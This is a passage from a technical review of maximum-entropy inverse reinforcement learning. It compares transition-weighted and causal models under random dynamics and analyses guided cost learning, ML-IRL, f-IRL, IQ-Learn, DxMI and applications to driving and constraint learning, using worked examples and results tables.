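The two models therefore coincide when the dynamics are deterministic and the starting state s₀ is fixed, with Z = exp V(s₀).

### The risky path

With random dynamics, a tempting repair is to multiply exp(−c(τ)) by the transition probabilities and normalize again:

p(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) ∏ₜ T(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t) / Z.

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* writes the likelihood in this form. Gleave and Toyer use an example simplified from Ziebart's doctoral thesis to show why this transition-weighted model still fails. An agent can reach a goal worth a reward of 1 by a safe two-step path, or it can try a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state with a reward of −100. The expected reward of the shortcut is −49.5.

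The safe path has a weight of exp(1), or 2.72. A successful shortcut has half that, 1.36, and a failed one has practically none. Without discounting, the three models give these predictions:

| Model | Probability of trying the shortcut | Probability that it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| exp(reward) only | 50% | almost 100% |
| Transition-weighted | 33% | almost 100% |
| Causal | about 10⁻²² | 50% |

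The first two models give the wrong probabilities for the coin flip itself. Moving the transition probability inside the exponential shows why, since the successful shortcut then has a score of 1 + log ½, or 0.31. The models treat luck as something the agent can choose, with log 2 (about 0.69) subtracted from the score for a fair coin and 13.8 for a one-in-a-million chance. The penalty for failure hardly matters, and increasing it from 100 to a million would leave the 33 per cent unchanged. Gleave and Toyer add that the model prefers the shortcut if the discount factor is small enough. If the first step is undiscounted, this happens when the factor is below 0.31, although the safe path has the higher expected reward at any discount.

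Levine's tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) finds the same fault in a general framework that treats control as probabilistic inference. It traces the fault to the backward recursion, which for the transition-weighted model is

Q(s, a) = −c(s, a) + log E[exp V(s′)].

The exponential lets a rare good outcome outweigh common bad ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this optimism as an artifact of exact inference. Both works correct it by considering only distributions that obey the true dynamics, which gives the causal recursion again.

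### What the 2016 footnote fixes

*A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* deals with random dynamics in a footnote. It argues that the cost parameters do not affect the transition probabilities, so these probabilities "factor out of all likelihood ratios" and the analysis largely stays the same.

This does solve a computational problem. If both the model and the sampler include the true transition probabilities, the importance weight is

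exp(−c(τ)) ∏ₜ T / [∏ₜ q(a_t|s_t) ∏ₜ T] = exp(−c(τ)) / ∏ₜ q(a_t|s_t).

Nobody needs to know T to compute it. The same cancellation made relative entropy IRL independent of a dynamics model.

But the numerator in this ratio belongs to the transition-weighted model, so the cancellation gives a computable estimate for the wrong model. The footnote's premise also fails in that model, because once an agent has taken an action, the probability of the next state is proportional to T(s′|s, a) exp V(s′), which depends on the cost. In the risky-path example, the rewards raised the probability of one outcome from one half to nearly 1.

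The premise does hold in the causal model, where only the action probabilities depend on the cost. The correct weight is then ∏ₜ π(a_t|s_t) / ∏ₜ q(a_t|s_t), where π is the optimal random policy for the current cost. Computing π requires solving the control problem after every cost update, which importance sampling was meant to avoid.

Smaller stakes make the effect on learning easier to see. Suppose a safe option has a reward of 0, and a gamble has a reward of 1 or −3 with equal chances. The gamble's expected reward is −1, so an expert who follows the causal model takes it 27 per cent of the time. The transition-weighted model predicts 58 per cent. Now suppose the controller already imitates this expert perfectly and the cost is the true one. A won gamble still gets 55 times the weight of a lost one, because the action probability is the same for both but exp(reward) is exp(4) times larger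 for the win. Won gambles therefore make up 57 per cent of the weighted samples but only 13 per cent of the demonstrations, so the next update moves the cost away from the true one.

The algorithm's policy and cost steps are also inconsistent with each other. The controller runs on a real robot and cannot control the random outcomes of its actions. If its entropy term counts only the randomness of its actions, the policy step leads to the causal policy for the current cost, which is the remedy in Levine's tutorial. The cost step, however, compares the demonstrations with the optimistic model. In the gamble, no controller can bring its divergence from that model below 0.56, so the importance weights can't all become equal as they would under the ideal sampler.

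### Which density the original weights contain

The cancellation works only if the true transition probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator, or in neither. It is unclear which density Finn and colleagues used in the 2016 paper on guided cost learning. They write the weights in terms of q(τ) and take its components from the controllers of successive iterations, which suggests that q(τ) includes only the controllers' action densities. But their appendix defines q(τ) as the product of the controller and the fitted linear-Gaussian dynamics. They also model the demonstrations with one Gaussian over trajectories, and averaging its density with the others makes sense only if all the densities are defined over the same variables.

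When the denominator of the weights includes only the controller, the weights estimate the partition function of the transition-weighted model. If the fitted dynamics were added to the denominator but not the numerator, trajectories with less likely transitions would get more weight, and the weights would estimate the partition function of the model that ignores transition probabilities.

The second choice would also make the weights extremely variable. In peg insertion, the state has 26 dimensions and a trajectory has 100 steps, so each trajectory has 2,600 noise values. If the fitted noise were accurate, the log density of those values would vary between trajectories with a standard deviation of √(2,600/2), or about 36. A single trajectory would then usually dominate the sum, however small the noise was, because shrinking the noise raises all the densities by about the same factor. This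 is a reason to leave the fitted dynamics out of a new implementation, but it is not evidence of what the original code did.

### The reward that fits the demonstrations

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, asked what one can learn about a reward from perfect knowledge of the expert's policy and the dynamics. They assume that the expert follows the causal model, with discounting. For any policy and any choice of value function v, they prove that exactly one reward produces both:

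r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)].

This formula assumes an entropy bonus with the standard weight. The policy places no restriction on v, the values of the states. With 10 states and 5 actions there are 50 rewards to find, but the policy supplies only 40 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add to one. The other 10 numbers are the state values, one for each state.

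Cao and colleagues confirmed this on a random problem of that size. From six starting points, an optimizer found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but differed from the true one. They then added a second policy, for an expert with the same reward but a discount factor of 0.25 instead of 0.95. With both policies, they recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

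Their appendix applies the result to guided cost learning, using the transition-weighted model. With a fixed time limit, the expert's policy normally depends on the time left. In a five-second task, moving to a better position can be worthwhile with four seconds to go but not at the last step. Under random dynamics, the model can generally match such an expert only if the learned reward also depends on time. With unlimited data, the best fit is then

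r_learned(t, s, a) = Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s) + constant,

where Q and V come from the true reward and the constant may differ between time steps. This is the advantage, the same quantity that AIRL's shaping term was designed to separate from the reward. The cost network of 2016 takes no time input, so it can represent this solution only if the state reveals the time or the policy does not depend on it.

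The learned reward implies a value function that is the same in every state. A demonstrator with this reward could choose each action for its immediate reward alone, because no state would offer better prospects than another. Cao and colleagues conclude that many IRL methods tacitly assume a myopic demonstrator. This conclusion is too strong for deterministic problems such as the road map, where the maximum-entropy model accounts for the routes still available after each turn and the true cost fits the data exactly without assuming myopia.

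Adding up the learned reward along a trajectory shows what goes missing when the dynamics are random:

learned reward of τ = true reward of τ − luck + constant,

where luck is the sum over steps of V(s′) − E[V(s′)], the amount by which each new state turned out better than expected. In the gamble, winning has a true reward of 1 and a luck of 2, and losing has a true reward of −3 and a luck of −2. Both get a learned reward of −1 relative to the safe option. The fit has found how much the expert dislikes gambling, but it no longer distinguishes winning from losing.

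The learned reward also fails if the odds change. Suppose the gamble succeeds nine times in ten, which raises its expected reward to 0.6. The expert would take it 65 per cent of the time, but a robot trained on the learned reward would still take it 27 per cent. The learned reward is Q − V, which equals log π, where π is the expert's old policy, so optimizing it reproduces the old action probabilities under any dynamics.

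### Nearly deterministic robots and noisy environments

With deterministic dynamics and a fixed start state, luck is always zero, so a good fit recovers the total cost of each trajectory up to a constant, at least where the samples cover the alternatives. The fit does not determine how that total is divided among the steps, so a robot whose dynamics have changed may still learn the wrong behavior from the recovered cost.

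A small amount of noise matters little. The difference between log E[exp V(s′)] and E[V(s′)] is about half the variance of V(s′). If noise typically changes the value of the next state by 0.1, the difference is 0.005 per step, or 0.5 over 100 steps, and much of that cancels if all trajectories are about equally noisy. Values are on the scale of log probabilities, so the same physical noise matters more when the demonstrator is more consistent, because differences in value are then larger and doubling them quadruples the variance.

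Guided cost learning fits linear dynamics with Gaussian noise around each trajectory. Ziebart and colleagues showed in 2010 that under such dynamics, with a quadratic cost, the noise only adds a constant to the causal values and so does not affect the policy. In the transition-weighted model, however, the noise reduces curvature. If V falls off as ½ks′² and the noise has variance σ², the model replaces k with k/(1 + kσ²), which is 1 per cent lower than k when kσ² is 0.01 and half of k when kσ² is 1.

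The 2010 paper tested the causal model on a simulated helicopter with noisy linear dynamics, using five imperfect demonstrations of hovering. The controller optimized for the learned cost performed at least as well as the demonstrations when measured by the true cost. However, the experiment gave the method the dynamics and compared it with a maximum-margin method, so it does not measure the harm done by using the simpler maximum-entropy model.

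For a robot arm, the size of the noise matters less than its effect on value. Free motion can be treated as nearly deterministic because noise barely changes the value. Contact may not be, because a millimetre's difference can determine whether a plate enters its slot or catches on the edge, and those outcomes have very different values. Z also depends on where the robot starts, since it equals exp V(s₀). Using one Z for demonstrations with different starting positions therefore treats an easy start as if the demonstrator had chosen it. This adds to the problem that the costs learned on the PR2 fitted the demonstrations only locally.

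In a noisy environment, a user can take the learned cost as evidence of which actions the expert preferred under those particular dynamics. This evidence is approximate, because a network with smoothness penalties and no time input cannot represent the advantage exactly, and the result of Cao and colleagues does not determine which approximation the network will learn. The cost is poor evidence of how the expert ranked outcomes. Even if it is about the same for a placed plate and a broken one after the same motion, the expert may have cared a great deal about the plate. Demonstrations of the same task under sufficiently different dynamics, such as a heavier plate or a more slippery grip, could reveal how the expert ranked the two outcomes, provided the user fits the causal model to both sets of demonstrations.

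## 2020 to 2025: convergence proofs and methods that avoid the estimate

An ICML reviewer worried about local optima. Finn and colleagues replied that any method with a nonlinear cost can have this problem, and argued that interleaving the cost and policy updates makes a good solution more likely for a fixed number of samples. The reviewer didn't mention that the alternation might also cause the cost and policy to cycle, because each is updated using an outdated version of the other.

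Proofs from 2022 and 2025 address both problems, but they apply to a simpler algorithm that weights all samples equally. Other methods from the same period also avoid importance weights on whole trajectories, but each has a different drawback.

### Equal weights for every sample

For any sampler q, the average log weight falls short of log Z by exactly D_KL(q ‖ p). Putting this average, −E_q[c(τ)] + H(q), in place of log Z turns the likelihood loss into

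L(θ, q) = (1/N) Σᵢ c(τᵢ) − E_q[c(τ)] + H(q).

The cost update lowers this quantity, and the policy update raises it by minimizing cost minus entropy, as the controller in guided cost learning does. The loss is exact once q equals p.

The gradient with respect to the cost is now the mean cost gradient over the demonstrations minus the unweighted mean over the samples. Guided cost learning would make the same update if every background batch contained a single trajectory. This update differs from the shortcut that Finn and colleagues rejected in 2016, which weighted the samples by exp(−c) and left out the density q.

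Equal weights are correct only if the sampler matches the model. In the example with three trajectories of costs 0, 1 and 2 and an expert who chose A half the time, the exact gradient for A's cost is −0.165, so a descent step should raise the cost. With a uniform sampler and equal weights, the gradient is 0.5 − 0.333 = 0.167, so the step lowers it. The update does not correct for a policy that lags behind the cost, so the policy must stay close to the distribution that the current cost defines.

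### One policy step for each reward step

Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, proved that a policy can keep up if the reward changes slowly enough. They look for the reward r_θ that maximizes the discounted log-likelihood of the expert's actions,

E_expert[Σ_t γ^t log π_θ(a_t|s_t)],

where π_θ is the optimal random policy for r_θ in the causal model. This choice avoids the errors that guided cost learning makes under random dynamics. The gradient is the expert's expected reward gradient minus the expected reward gradient under π_θ.

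*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) compares computing π_θ exactly for every gradient step to running a Markov chain sampler to convergence before each update of a model with an unknown normalizing constant. Zeng and colleagues' algorithm, ML-IRL, takes only one step of each kind per round:

1. Compute the soft Q-function of the current policy. Q(s, a) is the reward for action a plus the discounted rewards and entropy expected afterwards.
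2. Make the new policy's action probabilities proportional to exp(Q(s, a)).
3. Draw one trajectory from the expert and one from the new policy, and change θ by a step size α times the difference between their reward gradients.

If α is too large, the reward difference can overshoot its correct value. Suppose an expert chooses action A over action B 60 per cent of the time. The reward for A should then exceed the reward for B by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. The reward difference and the policy's log odds of choosing A both start at zero, and the policy closes a tenth of the gap between them in each round. With α = 10, the reward difference reaches 2.09 after three rounds, because the policy still chooses A too rarely. By round ten it has fallen to −0.79, as if the expert preferred B. With α = 0.05, it rises towards 0.405 without overshooting.

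Zeng and colleagues therefore make α proportional to 1/√K for a run of K rounds. If the reward stayed fixed, each policy step would multiply the error in Q by at most γ. Each reward step adds a new error proportional to α, so the total error settles at no more than 1/(1 − γ) times the error added per round, which is 10 times for γ = 0.9 and 100 times for γ = 0.99. Letting the policy adapt quickly and the reward slowly is known as two-timescale optimization.

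Their theorem shows that two averages over the K rounds shrink at least as fast as 1/√K: the gap between the current and the optimal log action probabilities, and the squared length of the likelihood gradient. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as many rounds. An algorithm that kept circling far from any solution would have a large average squared gradient, so the theorem rules out endless cycling. The algorithm can still get stuck at a poor local optimum, where the gradient is also zero. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, however, the likelihood is concave, so every point with zero gradient is a global optimum.

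The theorem assumes that the system can get from any state to any other under every policy, and that the influence of its starting state decays geometrically. A robot that can break a plate violates the first assumption unless the dynamics include someone replacing the plate. The reward's gradient with respect to θ must also be bounded and must not change abruptly. The reward networks in Zeng and colleagues' experiments violate this condition because their units compute max(z, 0), whose slope jumps at zero.

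The experiments also used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that trains one network for the policy and another for Q, instead of the exact Q-function. Each round had ten episodes of SAC training, five new trajectories from the policy and one reward update.

### Extending the proof to neural networks

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*, removed the need for an exact Q-function. They represent both the reward and Q by networks with one hidden layer of m units, which again compute max(z, 0), and update Q from a single observed transition per round. The average squared gradient shrinks at least as fast as K^(−1/8), apart from an error that vanishes as m grows. This rate is much slower than the one from 2022, since halving the K^(−1/8) term takes 256 times as many rounds.

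The proof also deals with local optima, but only for very wide networks. When the width m is large, each unit changes so little during training that the network behaves almost like a weighted sum of fixed features. The likelihood is then nearly concave, with an error of order 1/√m, and any point where the gradient vanishes is close to a global optimum. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this width requirement as a limitation. They also assume a finite set of actions. Their experiments used reward networks with 64 units per layer and trained policies with SAC on robots with continuous torques.

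The 2022 theorem covers smooth nonlinear rewards, and only its claim about global optima requires linearity, although Zhang and colleagues write that the guarantee applies only to linear rewards. Their own bound concerns the likelihood, which potential shaping leaves unchanged, so it does not establish their claim that the algorithm can recover the true reward.

Both proofs support the central idea of guided cost learning, that one can alternately improve a nonlinear cost and a policy without fully solving for either. They do not cover its estimator, because the algorithms they analyse do not use importance weights, reuse old trajectories or add demonstrations to the background samples. Their policy steps also lack guided cost learning's linear-Gaussian controllers and its dynamics fitted to a few trials.

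Guided cost learning also reverses the two timescales. It can update the cost many times between robot trials, while each policy step can change the controller only by a limited amount. Finn and colleagues relied on the importance weights to correct for the resulting lag, and neither proof establishes how well that correction works.

### f-IRL: density ratios for single states

Before these proofs appeared, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, had changed the objective. They compare how often the expert visits each state, ρ_E(s), with how often the optimal policy for the current reward visits it, ρ_θ(s). The method minimizes an f-divergence between the two, a family of measures that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions. For trajectories of T steps and an entropy bonus of weight α, the gradient is

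∇L(θ) = (1/(αT)) Cov[Σ_t h(ρ_E(s_t)/ρ_θ(s_t)), Σ_t ∇r_θ(s_t)].

The covariance is over trajectories from the policy, and h is a decreasing function that depends on the chosen divergence. For D_KL(ρ_E ‖ ρ_θ), h(u) = −u. Suppose each trajectory has one step, the policy visits states X and Y equally often, and the expert visits X 80 per cent of the time. The ratio of expert to policy density is then 1.6 at X and 0.4 at Y. With α = 1, the gradient is −0.3 for the reward of X and 0.3 for the reward of Y, so a descent step raises the reward of X and lowers that of Y.

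These ratios replace the importance weights. Ni and colleagues estimate them as D/(1 − D), where D is the output of a discriminator trained on single states. Guided cost learning multiplies action densities along a trajectory, whereas this method adds these terms, so small errors don't compound in the same way.

The formula requires samples from the optimal policy for the current reward, so the policy must still be updated as the reward changes. Its derivation also uses the transition-weighted model, so when the dynamics are random, the formula does not give the exact gradient for the policy that reinforcement learning would find.

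Ni and colleagues found that the gradient provided little guidance when the policy was far from the expert, so they compute the covariance over an equal mixture of expert and policy trajectories, an idea they credit to guided cost learning. Guided cost learning corrects for the added demonstrations by including their density in the weights, but f-IRL does not, so the gradient it uses in practice is biased until the policy matches the expert.

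f-IRL can learn from a target density over states instead of demonstrations. If it minimizes the reverse KL divergence, D_KL(ρ_θ ‖ ρ_E), the user doesn't have to normalize that density. A missing constant changes the sum of h by the same amount on every trajectory, which leaves the covariance unchanged. In one test, the target was a uniform distribution of positions across a room, and the learned reward helped a point robot explore in a later task.

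Ni and colleagues compared f-IRL with maximum-entropy IRL that used equal weights and a policy trained by SAC. With one demonstration of the ant robot, the best version of f-IRL achieved 82 per cent of the expert's return, and maximum-entropy IRL achieved 54 per cent. On three other simulated robots, the two methods were within two percentage points of each other.

New policies trained from scratch on the finished f-IRL rewards achieved between 82 and 102 per cent of the expert's return, and those trained on the maximum-entropy rewards achieved between 79 and 96 per cent. A reward learned with equal weights can therefore be reusable, at least for simulated locomotion.

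### IQ-Learn: one function for the policy and the reward

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, did away with the separate reward network. Their method learns a soft Q-function. The values and the policy follow from it as in the causal model, and so does the reward:

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a),  π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)),  r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)].

Substituting these formulas into the maximum-entropy problem leaves a single function to optimize. IQ-Learn maximizes

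J(Q) = E_expert[φ(Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)])] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)],

where φ discourages extreme rewards, for instance φ(x) = x − kx² with a positive constant k.

This objective still contains the partition function. Without the penalty, φ(x) would be x, and the first term would be the average reward of the demonstrations. The second term contains V(s₀), which is log Z in an undiscounted problem with deterministic dynamics and a fixed starting state. IQ-Learn represents this quantity with a network. It does not need importance weights because the sum at each state is over actions, not trajectories.

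Besides limiting the size of the rewards, the penalty makes the method depend on the dynamics, because it acts on a reward that connects each state to the next. Without the penalty, and with unlimited data, J(Q) reduces to the average of Q(s, a) − V(s), because the discounted differences between successive values of V along the expert's trajectories add up to the starting value. This is the average log probability of the expert's actions, so maximizing it is behavioural cloning.

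A computer can sum exp Q exactly over a few possible actions, but not over continuous actions such as vectors of seven torques. For these, IQ-Learn trains an explicit policy with SAC and approximates V(s) by the average of Q(s, a) − log π(a|s). This average is lower than the true V(s) by the divergence between the trained policy and the ideal one. The equal-weight loss has the same kind of error, but IQ-Learn's estimate covers only one action at a time instead of a whole trajectory.

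Garg and colleagues prove that J is concave in Q, so when Q is stored as a table, any local maximum of J is also a global maximum. This guarantee does not hold when optimizing the weights of a neural network. With one demonstration, IQ-Learn reached at least 93 per cent of the expert's score on five simulated robots. It also learned Atari games from images and 20 demonstrations, matching the expert on Space Invaders and coming close on Pong and Breakout. It needed about 300,000 steps, while comparable reinforcement-learning methods need over a million.

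The method does not, however, learn an explicit reward separate from the dynamics. On the one-legged Hopper robot, the rewards computed from Q had a correlation of 0.99 with the true rewards, but Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the computed rewards depend on the environment. Because the correlation was measured in the original environment, it does not show how well the rewards would work if the robot changed.

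### Comparing the scores

Zeng and colleagues compared these methods using one demonstration per task. ML-IRL's reward in this table depends on both the state and the action.

| Task | GAIL | IQ-Learn | f-IRL | ML-IRL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,816 | 2,981 | 3,075 | 3,122 | 3,593 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3,302 | 4,176 | 4,376 | 4,087 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 1,113 | 3,961 | 4,464 | 4,505 | 5,344 |
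| Ant | 1,154 | 4,363 | 4,572 | 4,984 | 5,926 |
| Humanoid | 3,016 | 5,227 | 5,244 | 5,241 | 5,351 |

The differences between f-IRL and ML-IRL are mostly small compared with the variation between runs. On Hopper, for example, the means differ by 47 points, while the standard deviations are 237 and 287. ML-IRL has a clearer advantage on the ant. The table omits guided cost learning, so it provides no direct evidence about what importance weights would have added.

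Results for the competing methods also depend heavily on who ran the experiments. GAIL scored 3,016 on Humanoid in this comparison but 233 in Garg and colleagues' experiments. Zeng and colleagues could not reproduce the published IQ-Learn results on Ant and Humanoid, so they copied those two scores from the original paper. They left AIRL out of the table because it performed poorly even after much tuning. Ni and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues had the same difficulty with AIRL.

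A second test used the ant with two disabled legs from the AIRL experiments. Zeng and colleagues trained a new policy for the damaged robot on each reward that had been learned from the healthy one:

| Source of the reward | Score with two disabled legs |
|---|---|
| IQ-Learn | −1.0 |
| AIRL | 130.3 |
| f-IRL | 156.5 |
| ML-IRL, state-only reward | 187.7 |
| True reward | 320.2 |

IQ-Learn's failure fits the limitation that Garg and colleagues described. The AIRL score is identical to the one Fu and colleagues published in 2017, so Zeng and colleagues probably copied it. Ni and colleagues' version of the table probably contains a copying error. It lists GAIL's ant score as −29.9, but that was GAIL's score in the 2017 maze task, and its ant score was −58.8.

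All these experiments trained policies for far longer than would be easy on a physical robot. Zeng and colleagues recorded scores after one to two million simulated time steps, whereas the PR2 robot learned to pour using at most 13,000 time steps per cup position. With that little experience, a policy may lag behind the changing reward, so correcting for the lag with importance weights could matter more.

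### Training an energy function with a diffusion sampler

The same approach has since spread to image generation. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image through a series of small changes, often 1,000 or more. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Diffusion Models with Energy-Based Models* (Yoon, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) compares the usual training to behavioural cloning, because the model learns to copy a prescribed path from noise to image. When the model takes only a few large steps, it leaves that path and the images get worse.

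Their method, DxMI, treats the diffusion model as a policy and each change to the image as an action. A second network assigns every finished image x an energy c(x), which plays the role of the cost. It defines the density p(x) = exp(−c(x))/Z, taking the entropy weight as 1. With q for the density of generated images, training seeks

min over c, max over q:  D_KL(p_data ‖ p) − D_KL(q ‖ p).

Each divergence contains log Z, so the subtraction removes it and leaves the average energy of the real images minus that of the generated ones, plus H(q) and a constant. This is the equal-weight loss again. Yoon and colleagues note that the objective had appeared several times before, and that their contribution is to use it with a diffusion model.

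Guided cost learning would be hard to apply here because its importance weights require the density of a finished image, which is an integral over all the noisy paths that could have produced it. DxMI needs no weights, but H(q) depends on the same density. Yoon and colleagues therefore minimize an upper bound on D_KL(q ‖ p) that favors randomness at each step and penalizes large changes to the image. Both quantities are easy to compute, but the sampler that minimizes the bound may not be the one that best matches p.

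The loss can also fall without limit if the energies of the generated images keep rising. Guided cost learning had a similar problem and solved it by adding the demonstrations to the background samples. DxMI instead penalizes the squares of all the energies.

If both networks can represent the data exactly, the solution of the minimax problem is for p and q to equal the data distribution. This result describes the solution but doesn't show that alternating updates will reach it. Yoon and colleagues report high-quality images after four or ten steps, and they examined the method more closely on two-dimensional points in eight clusters:

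| Method | Steps | Entropy weight | Distance from data | Energy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion | 5 | – | 0.967 | – |
| Ordinary diffusion | 1,000 | – | 0.123 | – |
| DxMI | 5 | 0 | 0.074 | 0.707 |
| DxMI | 5 | 0.1 | 0.068 | 0.898 |
| DxMI | 5 | 1 | 1.030 | 0.842 |

The distance measures how far the generated points are from the data, so lower is better. The energy test measures the probability that a real point has lower energy than a random one. Its best possible value is about 0.906. With five steps and a small entropy weight, DxMI produced better samples than ordinary diffusion did with 1,000 steps.

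Removing the entropy term hardly affected the samples but made the energy function much worse. The term is therefore needed for learning the cost, though it could be left out if the only goal is a good sampler. Too high a weight on the term is also harmful. With a weight of 1, the samples were slightly worse than those of ordinary diffusion with the same number of steps.

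## 2020 to 2026: driving, constraints, online learning and language models

While some researchers were replacing the importance weights on whole trajectories, others kept estimating the partition function from samples, in settings where good samples are easy to generate or their densities are known exactly. For example, a motion planner can list the sensible ways through a roundabout before learning starts, and a language model computes the probability of every word it generates.

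### Driving: candidates from a motion planner

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, learned what human drivers care about from recorded traffic. Their reward is a weighted sum of features such as speed relative to the limit, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Each demonstration has its own partition function, which covers only trajectories with the same start and goal, so the model doesn't treat an easy start as the driver's choice. The estimate is a plain sum over K candidate trajectories, with no density in it:

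Zᵢ ≈ Σₘ exp(R(τₘ)).

The candidates come from a planner that works in three steps:

1. It searches for collision-free paths, treating each path as an elastic band that obstacles push away and lane centres attract.
2. It smooths the paths with a simulated steering controller, so that a real car could follow them.
3. It finds the fastest feasible speed profile for each path and adds variations around it. If another car is approaching, it does this once for yielding and once for going first.

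The planner took about a minute to generate the samples for the whole training set, and the algorithm never sampled again.

An unweighted sum depends on how often the planner produces each kind of trajectory. Wu and colleagues deal with this by dividing the space of feature values into bins and resampling until each bin holds roughly the same number of candidates. If 90 candidates brake gently, ten brake hard, and all have the same reward, the unweighted sum gives gentle braking a probability of 90 per cent. Resampling lowers this to 50 per cent.

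Evening out the bins removes the effects of both the planner's sampling bias and the number of gentle and hard trajectories that are physically possible. Importance weighting would correct only for the first. The fitted model is effectively a distribution over feature values, in which a hundred near-identical ways of braking gently count as one option. That may well describe drivers better, but the result no longer estimates the original Z.

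The experiments used recordings from roundabouts. In the first, 113 cars drove without interference, and Wu and colleagues trained on 80 of them. In the second, 233 cars merged in front of or behind another car, and they trained on 150. The comparison included guided cost learning, the Laplace approximation of Levine and Koltun, and a method that replaces Z with exp(R) for the single best trajectory. The errors below are distances in metres between the predicted and actual trajectories. "New road" means a road layout absent from the training data.

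| Method | Free driving | Free driving, new road | Merging | Merging, new road | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner samples | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.066 | 0.072 | 6 and 5 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 60 and 90 |
| Best trajectory only | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 1,800 and 1,260 |
| Guided cost learning | 3.73 | 46.70 | 1.53 | 4.69 | 40 and 30 |

Guided cost learning did far worse than the other three methods, but the test is weak evidence about its estimator. The other methods received hand-designed features and had four or six weights to fit, while guided cost learning received raw trajectories and had to train two neural networks on 80 or 150 examples. Wu and colleagues suggest that the training sets were too small and too noisy for it. The published comparison doesn't include a version of guided cost learning with the same features and a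 linear reward, which would have shown what adaptive sampling adds in driving.

The comparison with the Laplace approximation is more informative, because both methods use rewards of the same form. In free driving the two methods were almost equally accurate, and the planner's samples mainly saved time. In merging, the samples halved the error. A likely reason is that a merging driver has two distinct options, yielding and going first, and the Laplace approximation accounts only for trajectories close to the one the driver chose.

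Wu and colleagues also report the likelihood of the test trajectories, on which their method did far better than the others. However, they computed this likelihood for every method against candidates from their own planner, which favours the reward trained to rank such candidates. The resampling step also helped less consistently than they claim. It reduced the error in free driving from 0.26 to 0.21 metres but slightly increased the error in merging, from 0.067 to 0.072.

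A fixed sampler works here because the designers already knew what sensible driving looks like, and every candidate from their planner is a drivable route to the goal. Wu and colleagues designed the sampler for ground vehicles and leave robot arms to future work. Since no candidate collides, fitting the reward never involves comparing a safe trajectory with a crash, and a car that uses the learned reward still needs the planner's collision check.

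### Constraints: learning what the demonstrator avoids

Sometimes the forbidden behaviour is the unknown part. Shehryar Malik, Usman Anwar and colleagues (2021) studied this case in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the reward r is known and that the demonstrator also obeys constraints nobody has written down. A network ζ gives each state and action a number between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed), and the probability of a trajectory is

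p(τ) = exp(r(τ)) ζ(τ) / Z,

where ζ(τ) is the product of the numbers along the trajectory. This is the maximum-entropy model with a cost of −r(τ) − log ζ(τ), of which only the second part has to be learned.

The background samples come from a policy trained under an earlier version of the network, ζ_old. If that policy is optimal, its density is proportional to exp(r(τ)) ζ_old(τ). The reward then cancels from the importance weight, which becomes proportional to

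ζ(τ) / ζ_old(τ).

In the example of three trajectories with costs 0, 1 and 2, suppose the demonstrator never chooses A, the one with cost 0. At first all three are allowed, so the policy produces A 67 per cent of the time. After some updates, ζ for A has fallen to 0.1, and reweighting the old samples reduces the estimated probability of A to 17 per cent without new trials. When ζ for A reaches zero, only the samples of B and C still count, about a third of the total.

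Adding a constraint therefore wastes samples but cannot produce a huge weight. Relaxing one is riskier. If ζ for A had fallen to 0.01 and the policy had been retrained, A would appear in only 2 per cent of the samples. If A then turned out to be allowed, each of those samples would receive 100 times the weight of the others.

Malik and colleagues limit this problem by using the weights to estimate how far the current model has moved from the policy that supplied the samples. When the divergence exceeds a threshold, they stop updating the constraints and train the policy again. Guided cost learning limited the controller's steps but not the changes to the cost. Malik and colleagues also transferred learned constraints to simulated agents with different bodies or rewards.

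### Online learning: an update for every observation

Guided cost learning collects all its demonstrations before fitting a cost to them. This is too slow for a target inferring the goal of the radar chasing it. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turns the sampled loss of guided cost learning into an update that processes one observation at a time and stores none of them.

The obstacle is again the log of the mean weight, which cannot be split into one term per sample. The paper replaces it with an upper bound. If all the weights lie between a and b, then

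log (mean of w) ≤ mean of log w + 2 log [(a + b) / (2√(ab))].

The last term does not depend on the cost parameters as long as the network's output and the sampler's density have fixed limits. Dropping everything that does not depend on them leaves the average cost of the demonstrations minus the average cost of the samples. This is the equal-weight loss again, so the method uses guided cost learning's sampler without its importance weights.

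The bound is a weak justification for doing so. The mean of log w is a lower bound on the log of the mean, and only the added constant turns it into an upper bound. For the three trajectories and a uniform sampler, the constant is 0.87, and the bound gives 0.97 for a log Z of 0.41. If the log weights can span a range of 200, as when each of 200 steps contributes a range of 1, the constant is about 199. A cost that minimizes such a loose bound need not come close to minimizing the likelihood loss. The paper acknowledges that the bound's tightness depends on the cost network and the sampler, and its evidence that the bound is useful comes from experiments.

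For each observation, the algorithm draws one sample from the current controller and changes the parameters by

θᵢ = θᵢ₋₁ − Pᵢ [∇c(demonstration) − ∇c(sample)].

The bracket is the gradient of the equal-weight loss. The new element is Pᵢ, a matrix that replaces the learning rate:

Pᵢ = [(Pᵢ₋₁ + Q)⁻¹ + ∇²c(demonstration) − ∇²c(sample)]⁻¹.

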